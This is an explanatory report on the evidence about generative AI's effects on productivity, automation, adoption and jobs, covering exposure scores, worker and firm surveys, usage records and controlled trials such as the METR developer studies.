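# Economic and Societal Effects of AI So Far: The Evidence on Growth, Automation and Jobs

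## How AI could change growth and jobs

Generative AI, usually just called AI in current writing on the economy, is software that produces text, code, images or actions on request. It became familiar to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude soon followed. Economists who study its effects are trying to work out how much more the economy produces because of AI, how much of people's work it automates, and what happens to their jobs and pay.

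AI's effect on growth can differ from its effect on jobs. A company could automate its call centre and save very little money, eliminating jobs while adding almost nothing to output. A drug company could use AI to find a compound that its chemists would have missed, adding to output without replacing anyone.

### From one task to the whole economy

Most of the direct evidence concerns tasks, the individual units of work within a job, such as answering a customer or writing a piece of code. A gain can shrink or vanish at each step from task to job to firm to economy.

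Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract by 40%. If drafting takes up a tenth of a 40-hour week, the lawyer saves 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week, but spends some of that time checking what the AI wrote. The firm gains only if the lawyer spends the rest on work that clients pay for and the partner who has to approve every contract can keep up. The economy gains only if the extra contracts are new business rather than business taken from other firms. The size of that gain also depends on the size of the industry. A 4% gain in an industry with 1% of the country's working hours adds about 0.04% to national productivity.

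Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describe the same leaks in more general terms in *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026). AI may profitably speed up only a small share of tasks in the economy. Steps that AI cannot help with may delay those it can. Firms also have to divert people and money to reorganising before they see a return.

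Radiology shows that a job can involve much more than the task AI learns to do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. AI did become well established in medical imaging, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI products that US regulators have cleared. Yet Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the US is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check a finding against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it and sign the report. An ageing population also needs more scans.

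### Labour productivity, capital and efficiency

Three measures come up often in the debate about growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American figures, gives the standard definitions in its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook. The example of a small firm shows how the measures fit together.

Suppose a firm has 10 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Together they produce $1 million of value added, which is sales minus the materials, energy and services the firm buys in. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so over 20,000 hours it is $50 an hour. The firm then buys software, and value added rises to $1.1 million with the same workers, hours and prices. Labour productivity rises by 10%, to $55 an hour.

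The firm's efficiency has risen by less than 10%, because it is also using more capital. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes* count software as capital, along with machines and buildings. Suppose the firm's capital provided services worth $300,000 a year before the purchase, and the software adds 20%, or $60,000. Capital earned 30% of the firm's income, so 20% more of it should raise output by about 6% on its own (0.3 × 20%). Economists call an increase in equipment or software per worker capital deepening, and it raises labour productivity with no gain in efficiency. The other 4 percentage points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If output had risen only to $1.06 million, TFP would not have grown.

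BLS uses a slightly longer version of the same sum:

*growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in labour composition)*

Labour composition, meaning the skills and experience of the workforce, could matter a good deal with AI. If firms stop hiring trainees and keep their veterans, output per hour may rise simply because the average worker is more experienced. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would attribute that gain to labour composition, not to total factor productivity.

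Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. It therefore reflects better management and economies of scale as well as technology, and it becomes inaccurate when firms make investments that statisticians don't count, such as retraining staff. These uncounted investments cause the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips and later overshoots. The way a firm buys AI also affects the measurement. If it pays a monthly fee for an AI system instead of buying software outright, the fee counts as a purchased service and is subtracted from the firm's value added.

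Small differences in these growth rates add up. In 2026 the economist Chad Syverson calculated for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, that if annual labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, GDP per person would be 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

### Why faster work can mean fewer jobs or more

Economists who analyse work task by task argue that job losses can't be calculated from productivity gains alone. If each worker produces a quarter more, a firm needs a fifth fewer workers only if its output stays the same. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the displacement effect. But it also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more, and people still have to do the tasks that machines cannot. Over time, new tasks also appear in which people do better than machines, which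 Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They attribute three decades of slowing US job growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

The size of the price effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. An industry might have 1,000 workers who each handle 100 orders a year. If AI raises that to 125 and firms compete, with wages as their only cost, the price falls by 20%.

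| Price elasticity of demand | Orders after the price cut | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more than before) | 100,000 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 111,800 | 894 |
| 1 | 125,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 156,250 | 1,250 |

The same gain in productivity destroys 200 jobs in the top row and creates 250 in the bottom row. These figures follow the model in Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), where employment equals demand divided by output per worker. Jobs grow when the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1, and faster technological change speeds up the growth or loss without changing its direction.

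Bessen's evidence comes from cotton, steel and cars. Output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but employment in the mills grew because people bought a hundred times as much cloth. By Bessen's rough estimates, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Demand for cloth became less elastic because a first set of clothes is worth a lot to people who have none, and curtains are worth buying once cloth is cheap, but eventually people have about as much cloth as they want. After that, further productivity gains cut jobs. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for part of that fall.

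AI's effect on jobs depends a lot on whether demand in the markets it enters grows strongly as prices fall, as it did for cotton in 1810, or only weakly, as in 1995. TPRI (2026), the Boston University research group where Bessen was executive director, argues that software is still in the growing phase, pointing to the many new products and additional developers that cheaper software has brought. Nobody has measured how demand for legal advice or accounting responds at prices lower than any charged so far.

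Bessen's rule holds only while people still do part of the work. Once a machine does all of it, extra demand creates no jobs. This has been rare, since Bessen finds that of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Bessen expected AI, too, to automate only part of the work for another ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time failed badly at many human tasks. That reasoning is now dated. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that current systems can operate browsers and office software and complete jobs of many steps under human direction. How much of the work AI automates therefore now has to be measured.

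The model also covers a single industry, and workers who lose jobs in one can find them in another. Syverson notes that rich countries moved from farms to factories and then to services this way. Whether such a shift goes smoothly depends on its speed. Past technologies of comparable reach, such as electricity, added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and the economy absorbed the effects on total employment. Syverson doubts it could do so if AI added 5 to 10 points a year, as some enthusiasts predict.

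### Which jobs are exposed

To look for these effects in the data, researchers need to know which workers AI is likely to affect. Most start with an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could speed up considerably, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The standard scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

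They began with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters, and separately OpenAI's GPT-4 model, then judged whether AI could cut the time for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. A task gets the label E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would. (Tasks that need image abilities had a label of their own, which the authors merged into E2.)

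Each occupation then gets three scores. Alpha counts only the E1 tasks, beta counts E1 in full and E2 at half, and zeta counts both in full. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, scores 0.2 on alpha, 0.4 on beta and 0.6 on zeta. Most later studies use beta. The paper's best-known result, also based on beta, is that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19% have at least half.

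Beta's half weight for E2 tasks is a choice, and it strongly affects the results. On the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed if only the chatbot counts, and up to 49% if all the possible software counts too. Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the tasks with seven newer models and found that nearly all the disagreement with the 2023 scores was in the E2 class. One version of their new index weights the seven models to fit records of what people use Claude for, and it puts 30 million Americans in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The older scores put 36 million there, and the version of the new index that leaves usage out puts 39 million there. If E2 gets no credit, however, the version fitted to Claude use counts more exposed workers than the older scores do, 8.6 million against 5.5 million. Mouchel and colleagues add that no data can settle how much credit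 is right. Some occupations' scores change greatly on the version fitted to Claude use, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

The ratings are less reliable than their wide use suggests. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on about 81% of tasks when deciding whether to assign the E1 label, which means a chatbot alone is enough. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. Humans and GPT-4 agreed much more closely on whole occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication that applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and got average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6.

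Exposure also doesn't measure whether AI would help workers or replace them, as Eloundou and colleagues stated explicitly, and it doesn't measure adoption, the actual use of AI by a person or firm. They rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but when Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, compared the scores with the company's usage records in 2026, they found no sign of people using Claude for it. Legal constraints, missing software and the need for a human check can all prevent people from using AI for a task it could do. In computer and mathematical jobs, the scores rated 94% of tasks as feasible for AI, while Claude covered 33%, on a measure that gives half weight to use that assists a person instead of automating the task.

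Usage records are also incomplete because they cover one company's customers, so a task that never appears in Claude's logs may be routine on another system. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares such records with a household survey and finds that the most common 5% of tasks make up 57% of AI use in the chat records but only 19% in the survey.

### Telling AI's effect from everything else

Researchers rely mainly on two designs to separate the effect of AI from other causes. The first is the randomised trial, which randomly selects who can use AI or which tasks they can use it for. With enough participants, access to AI is the only systematic difference between the groups, so researchers can attribute the difference in results to it. This is the most reliable way to find out whether AI speeds up a given task. But trials tend to be short and limited to narrow tasks, and they don't change the surrounding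 market. A trial with 200 programmers cannot show what happens to programmers' jobs once every software company has the same tool and prices start to fall.

To estimate AI's effect on jobs, economists mostly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If unemployment rises from 3% to 4% in highly exposed occupations and from 4% to 4.5% in unexposed ones, the estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases, half a percentage point. This method assumes that unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI, but the groups are very different. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed quarter of US workers earned 47% more than the unexposed even before ChatGPT. Anything else that affects office workers more than cooks could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The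 obvious candidate is the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, which began eight months before ChatGPT came out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) therefore presents the employment gaps in its payroll study as descriptive patterns and makes no causal claim.

The method can also miss or understate real effects. If AI raised unemployment equally in every occupation, the comparison would show no difference. Small effects can go undetected too. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their data would reveal a gap in unemployment of about one percentage point, but not much less. And since exposure scores usually determine the groups, a poor score puts affected workers in the comparison group, which tends to make a real effect look smaller.

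## Who uses AI, how often and for what

By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of adults under 65 who used it, whether at work or elsewhere, rose from 45% to 62%. These figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises them. Respondents come from a commercial panel, which is not a random sample of the population, but the working paper of the same title by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) reports that the survey closely matches government data on employment, hours, earnings and industry.

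### How often people use it

Two other surveys give higher figures. In March 2026, 55% of US workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 53% for August 2026. Both surveys count occasional users. Gallup includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year, and 30% of the Census Bureau's AI users hadn't used it in the previous week.

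Leaving those people out lowers the Census figure to 38% or 39% of all workers. That is almost the same as in the Real-Time Population Survey, where 39.2% had used AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), gives that survey's latest figure for daily use, which is 12% in November 2025. The surveys give fairly similar results when they measure the same frequency of use.

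| Survey of US workers | Any use at work | Past week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, spring 2026 | 45% | 39% | 12% (November 2025) |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | 55% | 38–39% | 13% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | 53% | 32% (a few times a week or more) | 16% |

Only a minority of employees use AI daily, but daily use is growing faster than overall use. A year earlier, 10% of employees used AI daily and 45% used it at all, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* for Gallup. Over the following year, daily use grew by more than half and overall use by less than a fifth.

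AI use varies widely by industry. In Gallup's August 2026 figures, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. Daily use in the other seven industries ranged from 8% to 17%. Use also varies by education and sex. Among AI users in Census Bureau data, 75% of those with a bachelor's degree had used it in the past week, compared with 59% of those with a high school diploma or less, and 30% of men used it every day, compared with 17% of women.

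In June 2025, 57% of adults told the Census Bureau that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). The share rose with income, from 40% of households earning under $25,000 to 77% of those earning $150,000 or more. Searching for information was the most common use, at 35%. Only 4.5% had used AI instead of hiring a person.

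### Why the figures for firms disagree

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a group of about 200,000 businesses, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the series.

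Surveys of executives give far higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Atlanta Fed's survey of American executives in November 2025 implied that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used it.

One reason is that some surveys count firms and others count workers. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms and 1,000 workers, only the ten largest firms use AI. They make up 10% of firms but employ 400 people, or 40% of workers. Half of their workers use AI, and a quarter of those use it every day.

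| What the survey counts | Number | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Workers who use AI daily | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |

The American economy is much more lopsided than this. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers, while the 95% of firms with fewer than 50 employees employ 27%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 41% of the large firms used AI in the surveys up to early October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. If all the other large firms adopted AI, the Census Bureau's headline adoption rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, although those firms may employ around a third of the workforce.

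Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, measured this difference with questions the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and early 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied, roughly 10% of those asked. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and these firms had 32% of all employees. Weighting firms by employment therefore closes less than a quarter of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

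Some of the remaining gap between the two surveys probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen notes that executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, where 10% to 11% of respondents answer "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to say they use AI, and Census respondents may think that trivial use doesn't count. The surveys also use different definitions of AI, and only 54% of the workforce was at firms using large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

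Survey wording also has a large effect on the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", so a company that uses AI only to write advertisements or sort invoices can now answer yes. The measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17% almost at once, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows.

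The old wording also made Europe look ahead of the US. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a survey that asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. On average, the share of EU firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production, or roughly 20% compared with about 4%. In early 2025 the American survey found that 7% of firms used AI in production, so the US was ahead on a like-for-like basis. Surveys of workers also find more AI use in the US than in Europe.

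Economists at the St. Louis Fed used the European ratio to predict that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, but half that share reported using it when asked the reworded question. The economists suspect that firms remember more uses when they see a list of eight named technologies than when they answer a single general question.

In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term and 24.2% in the first with the new one, so the change seems to have had little effect on the results.

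Payment records avoid the problem of wording but have their own gaps. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's rate for September 2026 as 55.9%, from a sample of more than 85,000 businesses. The sample consists of Ramp's customers, who may be quicker than most firms to buy software, although the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the rate as more than half of all businesses. Ramp's measure also leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software.

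Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of American businesses that use AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who do. Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work.

Company records give only a rough indication of AI use in developing countries. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic listed India alongside the US, Japan, the UK and South Korea as the countries that use Claude most. That ranking is by total use, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, can rank high even if only a small share of them use Claude.

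### Wide but shallow use

Workers use AI for a much smaller share of their work than adoption rates suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used AI during 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in 2024. They estimated that it saved 2.2% of hours. If the 39% of workers who used AI in the survey week worked typical hours, they used it for about 16% of their time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Executives use it less. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives use AI regularly, but that executives average only 1.5 hours of use a week.

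Use is also uneven within occupations. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Fewer than 3% of individual tasks have an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. Even in the occupations with the highest rates, such as information security analysts (85%), workers don't all use AI for the same thing.

Exposure scores rank occupations reasonably well but are far off for some. One common measure predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 17% do, probably because they handle confidential records. About 76% of computer and office machine repairers and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, roughly twice the predicted rates. Figures for small occupations like these are probably rough, since the survey covers about 14,000 workers across hundreds of occupations.

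Two people with the same job can use AI very differently, and Bick and colleagues find that age, education and sex explain little of how many tasks a worker uses it for. Experience seems to matter more. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs lend themselves to AI are more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes an initial effort, after which people find new uses more easily. If so, workers should use AI for more tasks as they gain experience. But the pattern could also arise because enthusiasts start earlier and use AI for more things.

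Most firms also don't use AI very intensively or at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff review by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). Among firms that do use AI, Bonney and colleagues find that 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

Some companies use AI far more than others. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic makes the AI it uses and builds its workflows around it, so it is close to the extreme. Ramp's index cannot show how much of all AI spending comes from such firms, because it counts a business with one subscription the same as one that spends millions.

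Use of AI computing could be concentrated among a small share of people, because some tasks need much more computing than others. Anthropic (2026) measures computing in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations with Claude, a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and building an app uses more than three times as many. One person who builds apps all day may need as much computing as dozens of colleagues who ask an occasional question.

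### What people use AI for

Workers mostly use AI to find information and to write. In the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, 37% of workers had used it to search for information or technical help, 32% to write, 32% to generate ideas and 31% to interpret, translate or summarise. Bonney and colleagues found that writing or editing was the most common use among firms whose workers use generative AI, at 85%. Firms that use AI in a whole business function most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

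Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorted conversations from spring 2026 by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. These figures cover Claude's chat and Cowork products but exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends. People asked for recipes most often around 6 p.m. and for sleep advice around 5 a.m.

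OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), also found that writing was the most common activity. Its finer breakdown is harder to trust. Bick and colleagues note that it classified more than 15% of chats as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. When a lawyer uses ChatGPT to edit a contract, for example, software that classifies the chat without information about the user's job counts it as editing rather than legal work.

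Because of this, records from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot differ from one another and from the survey on which tasks people use AI for. The correlation between any two of the four sources is no higher than 0.4. Some studies of jobs use such records to decide which occupations are most exposed to AI, so the same error affects their results.

### Automation and complementary use

Anthropic also tries to tell whether Claude does a task in a person's place or helps the person do it. It counts a conversation as complementary, which it calls "augmentation", when the user learns something, works through several versions with Claude (for example, drafting a letter over ten messages) or asks for feedback. It counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over the task with little further involvement, for example by asking Claude to translate a letter and taking the result.

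PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52% of conversations on Claude's chat service in November 2025 were complementary and 45% were automation. Automation dominates when companies connect Claude to their own software.

How much people delegate to AI also depends heavily on the product. In the June 2026 report, producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation and a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session. Across all kinds of output, people gave the AI 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, on a five-point scale. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of work. Chat figures will therefore increasingly understate automation as users move from chat to agents.

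These labels describe a conversation and give little information about the job around it. Someone who spends an hour refining a report with Claude may be doing work that used to go to a junior colleague, and someone who delegates a first draft may rewrite all of it. Claude's users are also an unusual group. Around 30% of those who answered Anthropic's survey worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment, and the survey left out infrequent users.

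Firms' reports are consistent with the chat records. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI for worker tasks used it only to help with those tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. AI had led to fewer employees at just 2% of firms, though this was more common at firms that used AI in many functions or had spent more on reorganising around it.

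### Speed of adoption and falling prices

Americans took up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 45% of adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached 20% three years after their introduction, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. At work, though, AI spread only about as fast as the personal computer had. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead, since anyone with a phone can try a free chatbot, while a household in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine.

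The price of getting a given result from AI has also fallen quickly, though estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price per token, for models with the same benchmark score, may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. In another estimate, the cost of solving mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and about threefold a year on another. Better algorithms contribute to the fall, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements make models three times more efficient each year.

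Falling token prices don't necessarily lower a firm's AI bill. The same summaries cost much less each year, but a firm that moves from summaries to agents that build software uses far more tokens for each job.

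## How much faster people work with AI

American workers estimate that AI saves them about 2% of their hours, but they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. Controlled trials don't depend on such guesses, but most of the trials economists still cite date from 2023 and 2024, when AI was much weaker than it is now. Those trials led people to expect that AI makes workers roughly 15% to 40% more productive and helps beginners most. Later trials in software have been harder to interpret, partly because few programmers now want to work without AI.

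### The experiments that set expectations

*Generative AI at Work* (2025, first circulated in 2023) is a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant that followed each customer chat and suggested replies. It did this in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The study used a difference-in-differences design because the company didn't assign the assistant at random.

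Most of that gain went to new and less skilled agents, who resolved about a third more issues per hour. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the AI learned from past chats what the best agents did and suggested it to everyone else. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

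In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks of the kind their jobs involve, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. The people with ChatGPT took 40% less time than the rest, and graders who didn't know who had used AI rated their work 18% higher. Those who had done worst on an earlier task without AI gained most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

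AI can also make results worse, as Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks built around inventing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and the others by 17%. The researchers also designed a business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84% of consultants solved it, compared with only 60% to 70% of those who used AI. A current model could probably solve that case, but AI can still make results worse when people can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

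The coding trials tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write the same small web server, and those with Copilot finished in 56% less time. Gains in ordinary work were smaller. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which gave Copilot to a random selection from 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The estimate is imprecise, and the data would fit a gain of anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it.

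The studies have different weaknesses. A professional can write a press release in half an hour without knowing anything about the client, which is rarely true of real work. The support and Copilot studies measured people doing their actual jobs, but they counted finished items without measuring how much each was worth.

Beginners don't always gain much, either. In a randomised trial of laboratory work, novices who could use mid-2025 language models were not substantially more likely to complete complex biological procedures, although they probably got somewhat further through the intermediate steps.

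### Slower work that felt faster

In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit research institute that measures what AI systems can do, published a result that contradicted the earlier trials. It had recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large, popular open-source projects, whose code is public and which anyone can offer to improve. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models from early 2025.

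Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial doesn't fully explain why they misjudged the effect. One possibility is that checking code is less tiring than writing it, so the time seems to pass faster.

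The slowdown has several plausible explanations. These developers knew their code very well, which may have left AI little to add, much as it added little for the best support agents. Most of them were also new to Cursor. Willison points out that the one developer in the paper with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster, though one case isn't enough to show that practice was the reason. Developers also wrote more code when they could use AI, so some of the additional time may have gone into longer solutions.

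The result applies to experienced developers working on familiar code with tools that are now nearly two years old. The finding about perception remains more relevant, because most later figures on AI and programming depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's developers were badly wrong about that even for tasks they had just finished.

### Why the follow-up trial is weak evidence

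METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. They had a median of 10 years' experience. By then many open-source developers were using AI agents such as Claude Code and its OpenAI rival, Codex. METR (2026) reports these results for the two trials:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
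|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) why the new data are an unreliable signal, so the 18% for returning developers does not establish a reversal.

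To compare work with and without AI, METR needs developers to do about half of their tasks without it. By late 2025 a growing share of developers refused, even though METR offered $50 an hour for work on their own projects. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial mainly measures AI's effect on those who expect less.

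Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined also told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four, for an average of 36%. If the developer holds back those four, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

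METR also lost some data after it had assigned the tasks, because developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks they did finish make working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. A developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, work on something unrelated for half an hour and then spend ten minutes checking the result. That task could count as 15 minutes of work or 45, and developers told METR they found the time difficult to report. This problem could push the estimate in either direction, but the missing people and tasks probably make AI look less useful than it is, so METR treats the estimate as a likely lower bound. METR also thinks developers became choosier because they were paid less than the $150 an hour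 offered in the first trial.

The lower-bound argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. If they withheld tasks on which AI only seemed helpful, the missing tasks would matter much less. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked this with the published data. Overall, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This suggests their predictions were somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger.

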